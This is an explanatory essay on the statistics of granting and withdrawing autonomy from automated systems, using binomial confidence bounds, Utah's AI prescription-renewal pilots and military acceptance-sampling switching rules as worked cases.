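# Promoting and Demoting Autonomous Systems on Short Records: Why the Thresholds Differ

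## What a short record can show

Companies and regulators usually give autonomous systems, such as software agents, robots and driverless cars, more freedom in steps. They first have people check what a system does, count how often it succeeds, and then decide whether to promote it, which means letting it act with less human review or over a wider range of tasks. A demotion restores the review, narrows the range of tasks or withdraws the system. Both decisions rest on a count of trials, often only a few dozen or a few hundred. Organisations tend to ask for more evidence before they promote than before they demote. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on how much they can learn from so few trials.

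Suppose a system has attempted 20 tasks and succeeded at 18. Its record is the 20 results, each marked as a success or a failure, and its pass rate is the share that succeeded, here 90%. The requirement is the highest true failure rate that the operator tolerates at a given level of autonomy. For work without review, this operator's requirement is 5%.

A system's true success rate is the share it would reach over an endless run of such trials, which nobody can observe. The observed pass rate varies around it by chance, even when the system doesn't change. In the 60,000 runs collected for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) on a standard set of software-repair tasks, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one unchanged configuration went through 32 scenarios five times. It passed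 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

An operator who sees only the pass rate can therefore make a false promotion, promoting a system whose true failure rate exceeds the requirement, or a needless demotion, demoting one whose true failure rate meets it. The 18-of-20 record could lead to either error. A system that fails one time in five, four times the tolerated rate, will still pass at least 18 trials in about 21% of 20-trial records. A system that succeeds exactly 95% of the time will pass 18 or fewer in about 26% of them.

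### The exact bound, step by step

The usual tool for such a count is a confidence bound: the worst (or best) true rate that the record has not ruled out at a stated confidence. The version that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 is exact, meaning that it uses the binomial distribution itself and no approximation to it. As Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains, it is a statistical test turned inside out. Pick a candidate for the true success rate, call it p, and work out how often a system with that rate would do at least as well as the record. For 18 successes in 20 trials the probability is

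190·p¹⁸·(1−p)² + 20·p¹⁹·(1−p) + p²⁰.

Suppose a system succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. If its true success rate were 80%, the probability of doing at least this well would be 21%. At 75% it would be 9%, and at 70% it would be 3.5%. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the lowest true rate for which this probability is at least 5%, which is 71.7%. The upper bound is the highest true rate for which the probability of 18 or fewer successes is at least 5%. That probability is 6% at a true rate of 98% and under 2% at 99%, and the bound is 98.2%.

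The record is compatible with any true rate from about 72% to about 98%. It doesn't justify promotion at 95% confidence, which would require the lower bound of that range to reach 95%, or demotion, which would require the upper bound to fall below 95%.

The 95% describes the method, not the particular system. An operator who promotes only when the lower bound exceeds the requirement will promote at most 5% of the unfit systems that come up for testing. The share of promoted systems that are unfit can be higher than 5%. If nearly every system tested is unfit, most of the promotions could be mistakes.

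Twenty trials also turn out to be a lopsided number. Even a perfect score would not justify promotion, because the lower bound after 20 successes in 20 is only 86%. But four failures in 20 are enough to justify demotion, since they push the upper bound down to about 93%. In a batch of seven trials, two failures would do. Part of the gap between promotion and demotion is thus plain arithmetic: where failures are supposed to be rare, one failure carries far more information than one success. (These figures assume that the operator fixed the number of trials beforehand. Looking after every trial calls for a sequential test, of the kind that some roboticists use.)

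### Records without a failure

If a system's true failure rate is q, it completes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1−q)ⁿ. For a clean record, setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which medical statisticians call the rule of three.

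| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate, exact | Rule of three | Success rate supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25.0% | 77.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% | 86.1% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 95.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Each further nine in the requirement multiplies the number of trials by ten. (Standard software often returns the two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the tails. It asks for 72 clean trials where the one-sided bound asks for 59.)

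Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the rule for small medical trials and use it to plan them. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive a protective treatment along with the drug and none loses hearing, the investigators can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough only because 31% is such a high rate to rule out. By the same reasoning, *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on networks, needs a few hundred runs per condition to show that damage occurs in fewer than 1% of runs.

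A single failure does not rule out certification, but it increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the number of episodes needed to certify, with 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails no more than 5% of the time: 45 if it never fails, 77 with one failure, 105 with two and 132 with three. At 95% confidence, the same calculation gives 59, 93, 124 and 153. The system with 18 successes in 20 already has two failures, so if those 20 trials counted toward a 124-trial test, it would have to complete the other 104 without a failure.

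Requiring 59 trials without a failure rejects many good systems. A system with a true success rate of 98%, which comfortably meets the requirement, passes only about 30% of the time. Longer tests that allow a few failures reject fewer such systems, which is one reason to run more trials than the minimum.

### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory courses teach a simpler formula, the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(pass rate × failure rate ÷ n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent trials follow a bell curve. With 18 successes in 20 trials, it gives an interval from 77% to 103%. With 20 successes in 20 trials, or one success in a single trial, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

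Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of language models using tools. To check how common these faults are, they drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

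*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) puts the 95% interval's coverage for 20 trials at 85.1% when averaged over all possible success rates, but finds that it drops close to zero at the extremes. A system up for promotion ought to be near the top of the scale. If its true success rate is 99%, it will produce a clean record of 20 trials 82% of the time, and each time the interval collapses to exactly 100% and misses the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 18% of the time.

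Bowyer and colleagues do not recommend the exact bound either, because they consider it too wide. They prefer the Wilson score interval, which is an approximation, or a Bayesian interval whose uniform prior treats every success rate as equally likely. Thulin estimates that exactness widens the two-sided interval by roughly 1/n, or about five percentage points at 20 trials, and notes that some regulators demand exact intervals anyway because their coverage never falls below the stated level. The choice matters little for promotion. Supporting a 95% success rate from a record with no failures takes 59 trials with the exact bound, 58 with the Bayesian one and 52 with the Wilson one. Under the Wilson rule, a system whose true success rate is exactly 95% would pass 6.9% of the time instead of 5%. Where a false promotion would do serious harm, seven more trials seem worth running to keep the exact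 bound's guarantee.

The Bayesian method gives the probability that the system meets the requirement, which is often what operators want to know. For 18 successes in 20 trials, that probability is about 8%. But the uniform prior treats a 10% success rate as being as likely as a 90% one before the first trial, and hardly anyone who had built and debugged the system would agree.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

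These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, the system does not change, and the test tasks resemble those it will meet in use. Real records break each of these conditions, often in ways that make the count look better than it is.

Trials that share a source are not independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a language model on school mathematics problems built from templates, with variants of the same template differing only in details. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of trials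 per source and ρ measures how alike the results from one source are. With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The loss is much smaller when the trials within each source are more varied. For example, 40 software tasks from two code repositories carried about as much information as 26 random ones.

Published counts can be hard to convert into independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers report. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used as n in the formulas above. A "0%" reported without a denominator may be rounded, so it can't be read as a count of zero.

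*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines an agent's success rate only for a fixed configuration of the model, the software around it and the environment. After any of these is updated, the old trials describe a configuration that is no longer running. Some of that evidence surely still applies, but the binomial formula has no term for how much.

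Their framework also shows why running more trials cannot correct for a bad choice of tasks. The variance of an average pass rate comes partly from luck within each task and partly from differences between tasks, and more attempts at the same tasks reduce only the part due to luck. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the overall success rate is 35%. If the second does, the rate is 65%. An operator who tests on one mix and deploys on the other can run a million trials and still be 30 points off. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues more generally that certificates of the risk agents pose depend on assumptions about modelling and about transfer to new conditions that audits do not test.

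What a short record can show also depends on whether somebody notices the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thorough the search for events was whenever a report lists none. A reviewer who misses half of an agent's errors will record clean streaks roughly twice as long as the real ones.

### While the evidence is insufficient

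Whether a record is sufficient is a statistical question once someone has set the requirement and the confidence level. The operator must also decide how to use the system in the meantime, which is not a statistical question. When the record is short, that period may last for most of the system's working life. If the system has succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, the operator still has to decide whether to review its work the next day.

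An operator could make review the default and let the system work unsupervised only while its record supports a 95% success rate. Promotion then takes 59 trials without a failure, or equivalent evidence, and a system already working alone can be demoted just because there is too little recent evidence. A second default leaves the system's status unchanged until the evidence is conclusive, so a record of 18 successes in 20 trials would neither promote nor demote it. A third presumes the system is fit and restricts it only once it is proven unfit, so a system with the same record would work alone.

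The choice among these depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which a confidence bound doesn't measure. Carter and Woolson accept looser error rates in pilot studies because a mistaken pass there leads only to another trial, while a mistaken pass in a late-stage trial could expose many patients to an ineffective treatment. The arithmetic already makes promotion and demotion asymmetric, and the default is the first source of asymmetry that people choose.

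## AI prescription renewals in Utah: 250 reviewed cases, then 1,000

When Utah allowed AI systems to renew prescriptions, it started with the most cautious of these defaults, in which a physician checks everything until a system has built up a record. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can waive a professional rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Participating companies include Doctronic, a telehealth company whose system may renew about 190 common drugs, and Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic whose system renews only maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety.

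A Doctronic patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with a national database of dispensed prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent health changes. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. Neither company's system may start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

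### What it takes to advance

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the phases for Doctronic's prescription renewals. In phase one, covering the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, covering the next 1,000, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what the parties will measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system and how often pharmacists ask for a physician, but sets no required level for any measure.

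Legion's gates do have figures. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before anything reaches a pharmacy. They must agree on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random sampling follows. (A later page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, describes the same stages without the percentages.)

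Accounts differ on the threshold in Doctronic's rule. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, puts it at 250 patients, as the signed text does. *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a note from the law firm Hooper Lundy, puts it at 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move.

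Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only a 10% sample at that stage. But the signed agreement allows sampling only in phase three, and the Office's list of amendments does not change the phase-two review, so physicians must still review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals.

Counting by group matters because a pooled record may contain very few cases from a dangerous class of drugs. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, a pooled record of 250 would contain about five, and even if all five were clean, the failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%. With 250 clean cases in the group, the most it could be falls to 1.2%. But counting by group takes longer. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, and if the medication groups follow them, physicians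 will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group can advance.

The amended rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the signed text counted patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second renewal, and sometimes a third. Two renewals for one patient are based on the same medical history, so they are not independent trials.

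Reaching 250 filled prescriptions proves little by itself, because a system that physicians overruled in every fifth case would also get there, only more slowly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that clinical tools ordinarily must meet a numeric agreement rate before they move to lighter monitoring, and that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". Doctronic's signed agreement contains no such number, so its promotion depends on the Office's judgement.

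### How often a system would pass Legion's gates

Agreement on more than 98% of 250 requests means at most 4 disagreements, and agreement on more than 99% of 1,000 means at most 9. If d is the system's true disagreement rate and the requests are independent, the probability of passing the 250-request gate is

P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) · dᵏ · (1−d)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 4.

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 250 requests are the disagreements. Quality engineers plot this probability against d as an operating characteristic curve. A perfect gate would pass every system below the tolerated rate and none above it, so its curve would drop vertically at that rate. The curve for a real gate falls gradually, and it falls more gradually when there are fewer trials.

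| True disagreement rate | Passes 250-request gate | Passes 1,000-request gate | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.1% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 89.2% | 45.7% | 40.8% |
| 1.5% | 67.8% | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 12.8% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 4% | 2.7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The 250-request gate is imprecise. It passes about 13% of systems with a true disagreement rate of 3% and stops about 11% of those with a rate of 1%. A system that passes with 4 disagreements could have a true rate of up to 3.6%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a true rate of 2% at that confidence, Utah would have to allow only one disagreement in 250, and then a system with a true rate of 1% would pass just 29% of the time.

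The 1,000-request gate is the main test. Even a bare pass, with nine disagreements, rules out a true disagreement rate above about 1.6%, so it establishes the 98% agreement that the earlier gate only suggests. The gate is also strict enough that a system physicians disagree with 1% of the time will fail more often than it passes. Legion would need a true rate of about 0.5% to be reasonably sure of passing.

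Utah collects this better evidence after the pharmacy has received the prescription. If a system with a 3% disagreement rate passes the 250-request gate, and the disputes concern renewals rather than escalations, patients will receive about 30 disputed renewals over the next 1,000 requests. Some may take the drug before a physician reads the file. The early gate is worth having because it stops most such systems. Across all systems with a 3% rate that enter the pilot, it cuts the average number of disputed renewals from 30 to about four.

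The Office could also reduce the number of disputed renewals by withdrawing a system at its tenth disagreement, when it can no longer pass. At a 3% disagreement rate, that comes on average around request 333, so patients would receive ten disputed renewals instead of 30. The Office's account of Legion's terms includes no such stopping rule, although the Office can end any of these agreements when it chooses.

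Physicians would have the least evidence for a demotion in phase three, when the system works most freely, because sampling replaces full review. Suppose that the system handles 1,000 renewals a month in that phase and its disagreement rate jumps from 1% to 5%. About 50 disputed renewals would go out each month, but a 5% sample would contain only two or three of them on average. An alarm set at three disagreements in that sample of 50 would have a 46% chance of catching the change in any given month. A 10% sample with the alarm set at four would have a 74% chance. Doctronic's agreement allows either sample size and sets no alarm level.

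### Doctronic's first five months

Utah published Doctronic's first five months of results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding. A second physician reviewed those cases, which brought the share of all recommended renewals that at least one physician found appropriate to 97%. Physicians also judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

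Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither outlet gives the number of cases. That number is essential for judging rare harms, but it hardly matters for judging whether Doctronic's system would pass a gate like Legion's. Even 3 disagreements in 33 renewals, or 9%, would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate is above 2%. On the first reviewer's count, the system would almost certainly fail such a gate.

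The result also depends on what counts as a case. If escalations count as well as renewals, first reviewers agreed with the system on about 85% of all requests (91% of 72%, plus 69% of 28%). Counting only renewals lets a company raise its score by having the system escalate doubtful cases, which then drop out of the total. Some patients then wait for a physician they don't need, which by Doctronic's figures happened to nearly 9% of everyone who asked for a renewal.

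Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of these cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, quoted in TechTarget, welcomed the caution and was in no hurry to see it reduced. That seems right, because a retuned system would start renewing kinds of prescriptions that the old one had escalated, and the record of past renewals would contain few cases like them. In the same article, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns more broadly that vendors may change a tool substantially after its approval without facing the original level of scrutiny.

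Agreement between a physician and the system is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the physician and the system could both approve an unsafe renewal, and it would count as a success. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a dispensing database shows which drugs a patient collected but may lack recent test results, diagnoses and hospital notes, and that such gaps matter most in chronic illness, which Doctronic's pilot covers. The Office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or take a free telehealth visit, and record their reasons if they decline. It argued that many patients have no regular doctor and that pharmacists and telehealth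 services already renew drugs with limited information.

The reviewers, moreover, were Doctronic's own physicians. The Office has begun an independent evaluation, which could show whether outside physicians object more often.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Because physicians approved every prescription in that period, the absence of incidents is reassuring about the software and the physicians together, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened without the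 physicians.

### When physicians disagree with one another

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with Doctronic's system about as often as they agree with each other. If so, physicians disagree with each other on roughly 9% of renewals. At that rate, an ordinary physician tested in place of the software would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing Legion's 250-request gate.

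A 98% gate therefore makes sense only where physicians agree with one another at least that often. They may do so on Legion's narrower task, since its patients are stable and its list of drugs is short. If they don't, the gate will stop good and bad systems alike, or systems will pass because reviewers have become less willing to object, and neither outcome would show whether the renewals are safe.

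Doctronic's second reviewer addresses part of the problem, because some objections reflect one physician's habits. In most of the disputed cases, the second physician thought the extra information was unnecessary. But this second review can only raise agreement, because nobody rechecks the renewals that the first physician approved, some of which may be wrong.

Doctronic's published percentages don't show how many wrong renewals were counted as agreements. Suppose that 5% of the system's renewals are wrong, and that each physician independently notices 80% of the wrong ones and objects to 5% of the sound ones. The first reviewer would approve 91% of renewals, and at least one of two reviewers would approve 97%, as in Doctronic's results. The same rounded figures would result if only 3% were wrong and each physician noticed all of those but independently objected to 6% of the sound ones. But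 1.8% of all renewals would be wrong and still count as agreements in the first example, compared with none in the second.

Two physicians could instead independently judge the same random sample of cases, including those where the system and the first physician agree. The Office could then compare how often the system disagrees with physicians to how often physicians disagree with each other. This would fit the Doctronic agreement, whose goal is equivalence with physicians' own decisions, but it would take far more than 250 cases. Suppose both disagreement rates are 9% and the Office wants to show that the system's is no more than two percentage points higher. With two separate samples, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, the Office would need about 2,500 cases in each sample. Using the same cases for both comparisons could reduce that number, but probably not to 250.

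### How Utah takes autonomy back

Demotion in Utah doesn't require a set number of cases or errors. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, either side may end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can also demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. To be promoted to sampling, by contrast, Legion must complete 1,250 reviewed requests with no more than 13 disagreements.

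The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has so far preferred to narrow what Doctronic's system may do. In May 2026 it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and other drugs of the same type. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed that the software ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before each refill, and send the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. These patients would also start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about day 90 and need current laboratory results on file. The Office also proposed that the software never renew short courses of steroids, and that patients on long-term prednisone see a physician at day 60 and every quarter after that. Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

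Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised these concerns from clinical knowledge, without citing a patient the system had harmed. That was a sensible basis for acting, because a few hundred pooled renewals would include only a handful for flecainide, too few to show whether the system handled it safely. Removing one drug also has little downside, because the system keeps working on the others and its record on them still counts. But the episode weakens part of the memorandum's case for leaving full medical records optional. The Office had argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which such records matter most, but a few pages later it asked for laboratory results before refills of several drugs still on the list.

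The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since confirmed the removal of flecainide and of butalbital, which was on the list as an ingredient in a headache medicine. The office says its general rule is to require more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. Under that rule, the same record could justify promoting the system for an allergy tablet but not for a blood thinner.

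On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for a much broader demotion, the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot pending further discussion. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment of doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who are not reassessed may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

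The Office and the state's licensing division refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They pointed out that a physician still reviewed every refill, so the pilot already met the ordinary standard of care. They also claimed "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks were not met, and invited the Board to examine the data with them.

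The reply is persuasive for phase one, when suspension would have ended a service without reducing risk much. It is less reassuring about phase two, when physicians review renewals only after the system has sent them. Doctronic's signed agreement also contains no numerical benchmarks, so neither the company nor the Board can tell from it which results would trigger cancellation. On 21 May the Board voted unanimously to ratify the letter and to hold a joint meeting with the Office on how to regulate such pilots (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

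In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every order, and Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. In October the Office's published rules still required its approval before the move to phase two. By then Doctronic's 12-month term was running out. An extension requires a new decision by the Office. Without one, the exemption ends and the ordinary prescribing rules apply again, so Doctronic's system can lose all of its autonomy even if it has produced no bad results.

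## Factory inspection: ten accepted lots to relax, one rejected lot to return

Utah set figures for promoting Legion's system but none for demoting it. Factory inspectors have long had written figures for both. In acceptance sampling, a buyer's inspector takes a random sample from each lot (a batch of one product made under the same conditions), counts the defective items, and accepts or rejects the whole lot. The inspector then uses the supplier's record over several lots to decide how strictly to check the next one. Good results earn the supplier lighter checking, as they do for an autonomous system under review.

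The best-known rules come from the US military. Their last edition was the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), usually called MIL-STD-105E. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already issued its own version, ISO 2859. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) reports that the first ISO edition, in 1974, was the military standard with minor changes. Both bodies intended the rules to cover paperwork and administrative procedures as well as goods.

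### What one sample can decide

A buyer first chooses an acceptable quality level, the highest average defect rate it considers satisfactory. Suppose this is 4% and each lot contains 100 items. Under the standard, the inspector samples 20 items from each lot and accepts the lot if no more than two are defective.

The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a lot whose quality is exactly at the acceptable level, which is about 4.4% for this plan. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a lot of some specified bad quality. The Department of Defense tabulates the quality at which this probability is 10% or 5%. Under this plan, a lot with a 28% defect rate has a 5% chance of being accepted. The producer's risk corresponds to a needless demotion and the consumer's risk to a false promotion.

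The plan strongly favours the supplier. If 8% of a supplier's items are defective, twice the acceptable level, 79% of its lots still pass. An inspector who judged each lot on its own would take a long time to notice such a supplier, so the standard adds rules that use the results of several lots.

### The switching rules

Inspection starts at a normal level. Under tightened inspection, the inspector usually takes a sample of the same size but allows fewer defective items, one instead of two in the example. Under reduced inspection, the sample shrinks, from 20 items to eight in the example. The table gives the main trigger for each change. The ISO column follows a chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization gives the same two rules for entering and leaving tightened inspection.

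| Change of level | MIL-STD-105E | ISO 2859-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 lots rejected out of 5 or fewer in a row | The same |
| Tightened to normal | 5 lots accepted in a row | The same |
| Normal to reduced | 10 lots accepted in a row | A "switching score" of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 lot rejected | The same |
| Tightened to no sampling at all | 5 lots rejected while on tightened | The same |

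For reduced inspection, the military standard also requires that the samples from the ten lots contain few enough defectives in total, that production be steady, and that the authority in charge want the change. A supplier can lose reduced inspection without having a lot rejected if production becomes irregular or the authority thinks some other condition warrants it. If the number of defectives in a reduced sample falls between the limits for accepting and rejecting a lot, the inspector accepts the lot but returns to normal inspection for the next one. Officials can therefore use their discretion to withhold a promotion or order a demotion, but they can't grant reduced inspection to a supplier that hasn't met the numerical requirements.

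ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) introduced a new procedure for reaching reduced inspection and closed the gap between the two limits, so that every reduced sample leads to acceptance or rejection. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition, adds an even lighter level called skip-lot inspection, in which the inspector does not check some randomly chosen lots. Both the producer and the product must qualify for it.

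### How long the climb takes

Requiring ten accepted lots to relax inspection but only one rejected lot to return to normal sounds harsh. To see how harsh it is, we can ignore tightened inspection and the extra conditions, and assume that each lot passes independently with the same probability p under normal or reduced inspection.

Let E(k) be the average number of lots it takes to get k acceptances in a row. To reach k, the supplier must first reach k − 1, which takes E(k−1) lots on average, and then submit one more. With probability 1 − p that lot fails and the count starts again from zero. So

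E(k) = E(k−1) + 1 + (1−p)·E(k), which gives E(k) = (E(k−1) + 1)/p.

Starting from E(0) = 0, this adds up to

E(k) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ = (1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ·(1−p)).

Once on reduced inspection, the supplier stays until its first rejection, which takes 1/(1−p) lots on average.

| Chance that a lot passes | Average climb to reduced (lots) | Average stay (lots) | Share of lots on reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
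| 99% | 10.6 | 100 | 90% |
| 95% | 13.4 | 20 | 60% |
| 90% | 18.7 | 10 | 35% |
| 80% | 41.6 | 5 | 11% |

A supplier whose lots pass 95% of the time spends most of its time on reduced inspection. A single rejection ends reduced inspection, but the supplier needs only about 13 lots to qualify again. If the first rejection ended it for good, the same supplier would have less than a 1% chance of still being on reduced inspection after 100 lots.

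A more lenient rule would help both good and poor suppliers. If the inspector withdrew reduced inspection only after two rejections in a row, the share of lots under reduced inspection would rise from 60% to 97% for the 95% supplier and from 11% to 42% for the 80% supplier.

The last column of the table is p¹⁰, the probability that ten lots in a row all pass, because under the simplified rules a supplier is on reduced inspection exactly when its last ten lots have all passed. Promotion takes ten accepted lots and demotion only one rejected lot, but both follow from this single requirement.

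The rules for tightened inspection set separate thresholds for entering and leaving it. A supplier with one failed lot in its last five stays at its current level, whether normal or tightened. This gap between the thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis, stops a supplier from changing level with every stray result. Some schemes for software agents build it in deliberately.

These rules work only because a demoted supplier keeps delivering. The inspector keeps sampling, and each lot adds to the record that could restore the supplier's status. A supplier that loses sampling inspection altogether can't regain its status this way. The Department of Defense requires it to correct the problem before restarting on tightened inspection.

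### What switching does to the errors

*Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974) models all three levels operating together as linked Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the present state, here the current level and the progress toward a switch. For a supplier with a constant defect rate, the model gives the share of lots rejected and the average number of lots before the rules end sampling.

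The next table uses Brown and Rutemiller's results for the plan described above, with lots of 100 and an acceptable level of 4%. The second column is the binomial calculation for normal inspection alone. The fourth is derived from the average sample sizes they report, since inspectors sample eight items from a lot on reduced inspection and 20 from any other lot.

| True defect rate | Lots rejected, normal inspection only | Lots rejected, with switching | Share of lots on reduced | Lots before sampling ends |
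|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 88% | 664,173 |
| 4% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 31% | 661 |
| 6% | 11.5% | 16.8% | 2–3% | 59 |
| 8% | 21.2% | 33.1% | under 1% | 25 |
| 12% | 43.7% | 60.5% | under 1% | 15 |

Switching reduces both kinds of error because it uses earlier lots as evidence about the next one. Compared with normal inspection alone, it rejects fewer lots from suppliers better than the acceptable level and more from suppliers worse than it. For a better supplier with a 2% defect rate, it also cuts the average sample from 20 items to 9.5. No single plan with a 20-item sample could reduce both errors, since allowing more defective items would get more lots accepted from good and bad suppliers alike.

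The full rules are stricter than the simplified ones for a supplier with exactly 4% defective items. Its lots pass normal inspection 95.6% of the time, so the ten-lot rule alone would put it on reduced inspection for about 64% of lots. Under the full rules, the figure is 31%, mainly because they also limit total defectives. Ten accepted lots with two defectives in each sample would satisfy the ten-lot rule, but a tenth of the sampled items would be bad.

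Brown and Rutemiller point out that even a supplier whose quality never worsens will eventually have its sampling stopped, unless it makes no defective items. At a 4% defect rate, this takes 661 lots on average. Their analysis covers the 1963 edition, which ended sampling once a supplier had spent ten lots in a row on tightened inspection. The 1989 edition instead ends it at the fifth rejection on tightened inspection. This change lowers the chance that a period of tightened inspection ends with sampling being stopped. The chance falls from about 32% to 12% for the supplier at 4%, but only from 87% to 83% for one at 8%, so counting rejections separates the two suppliers better than counting lots does.

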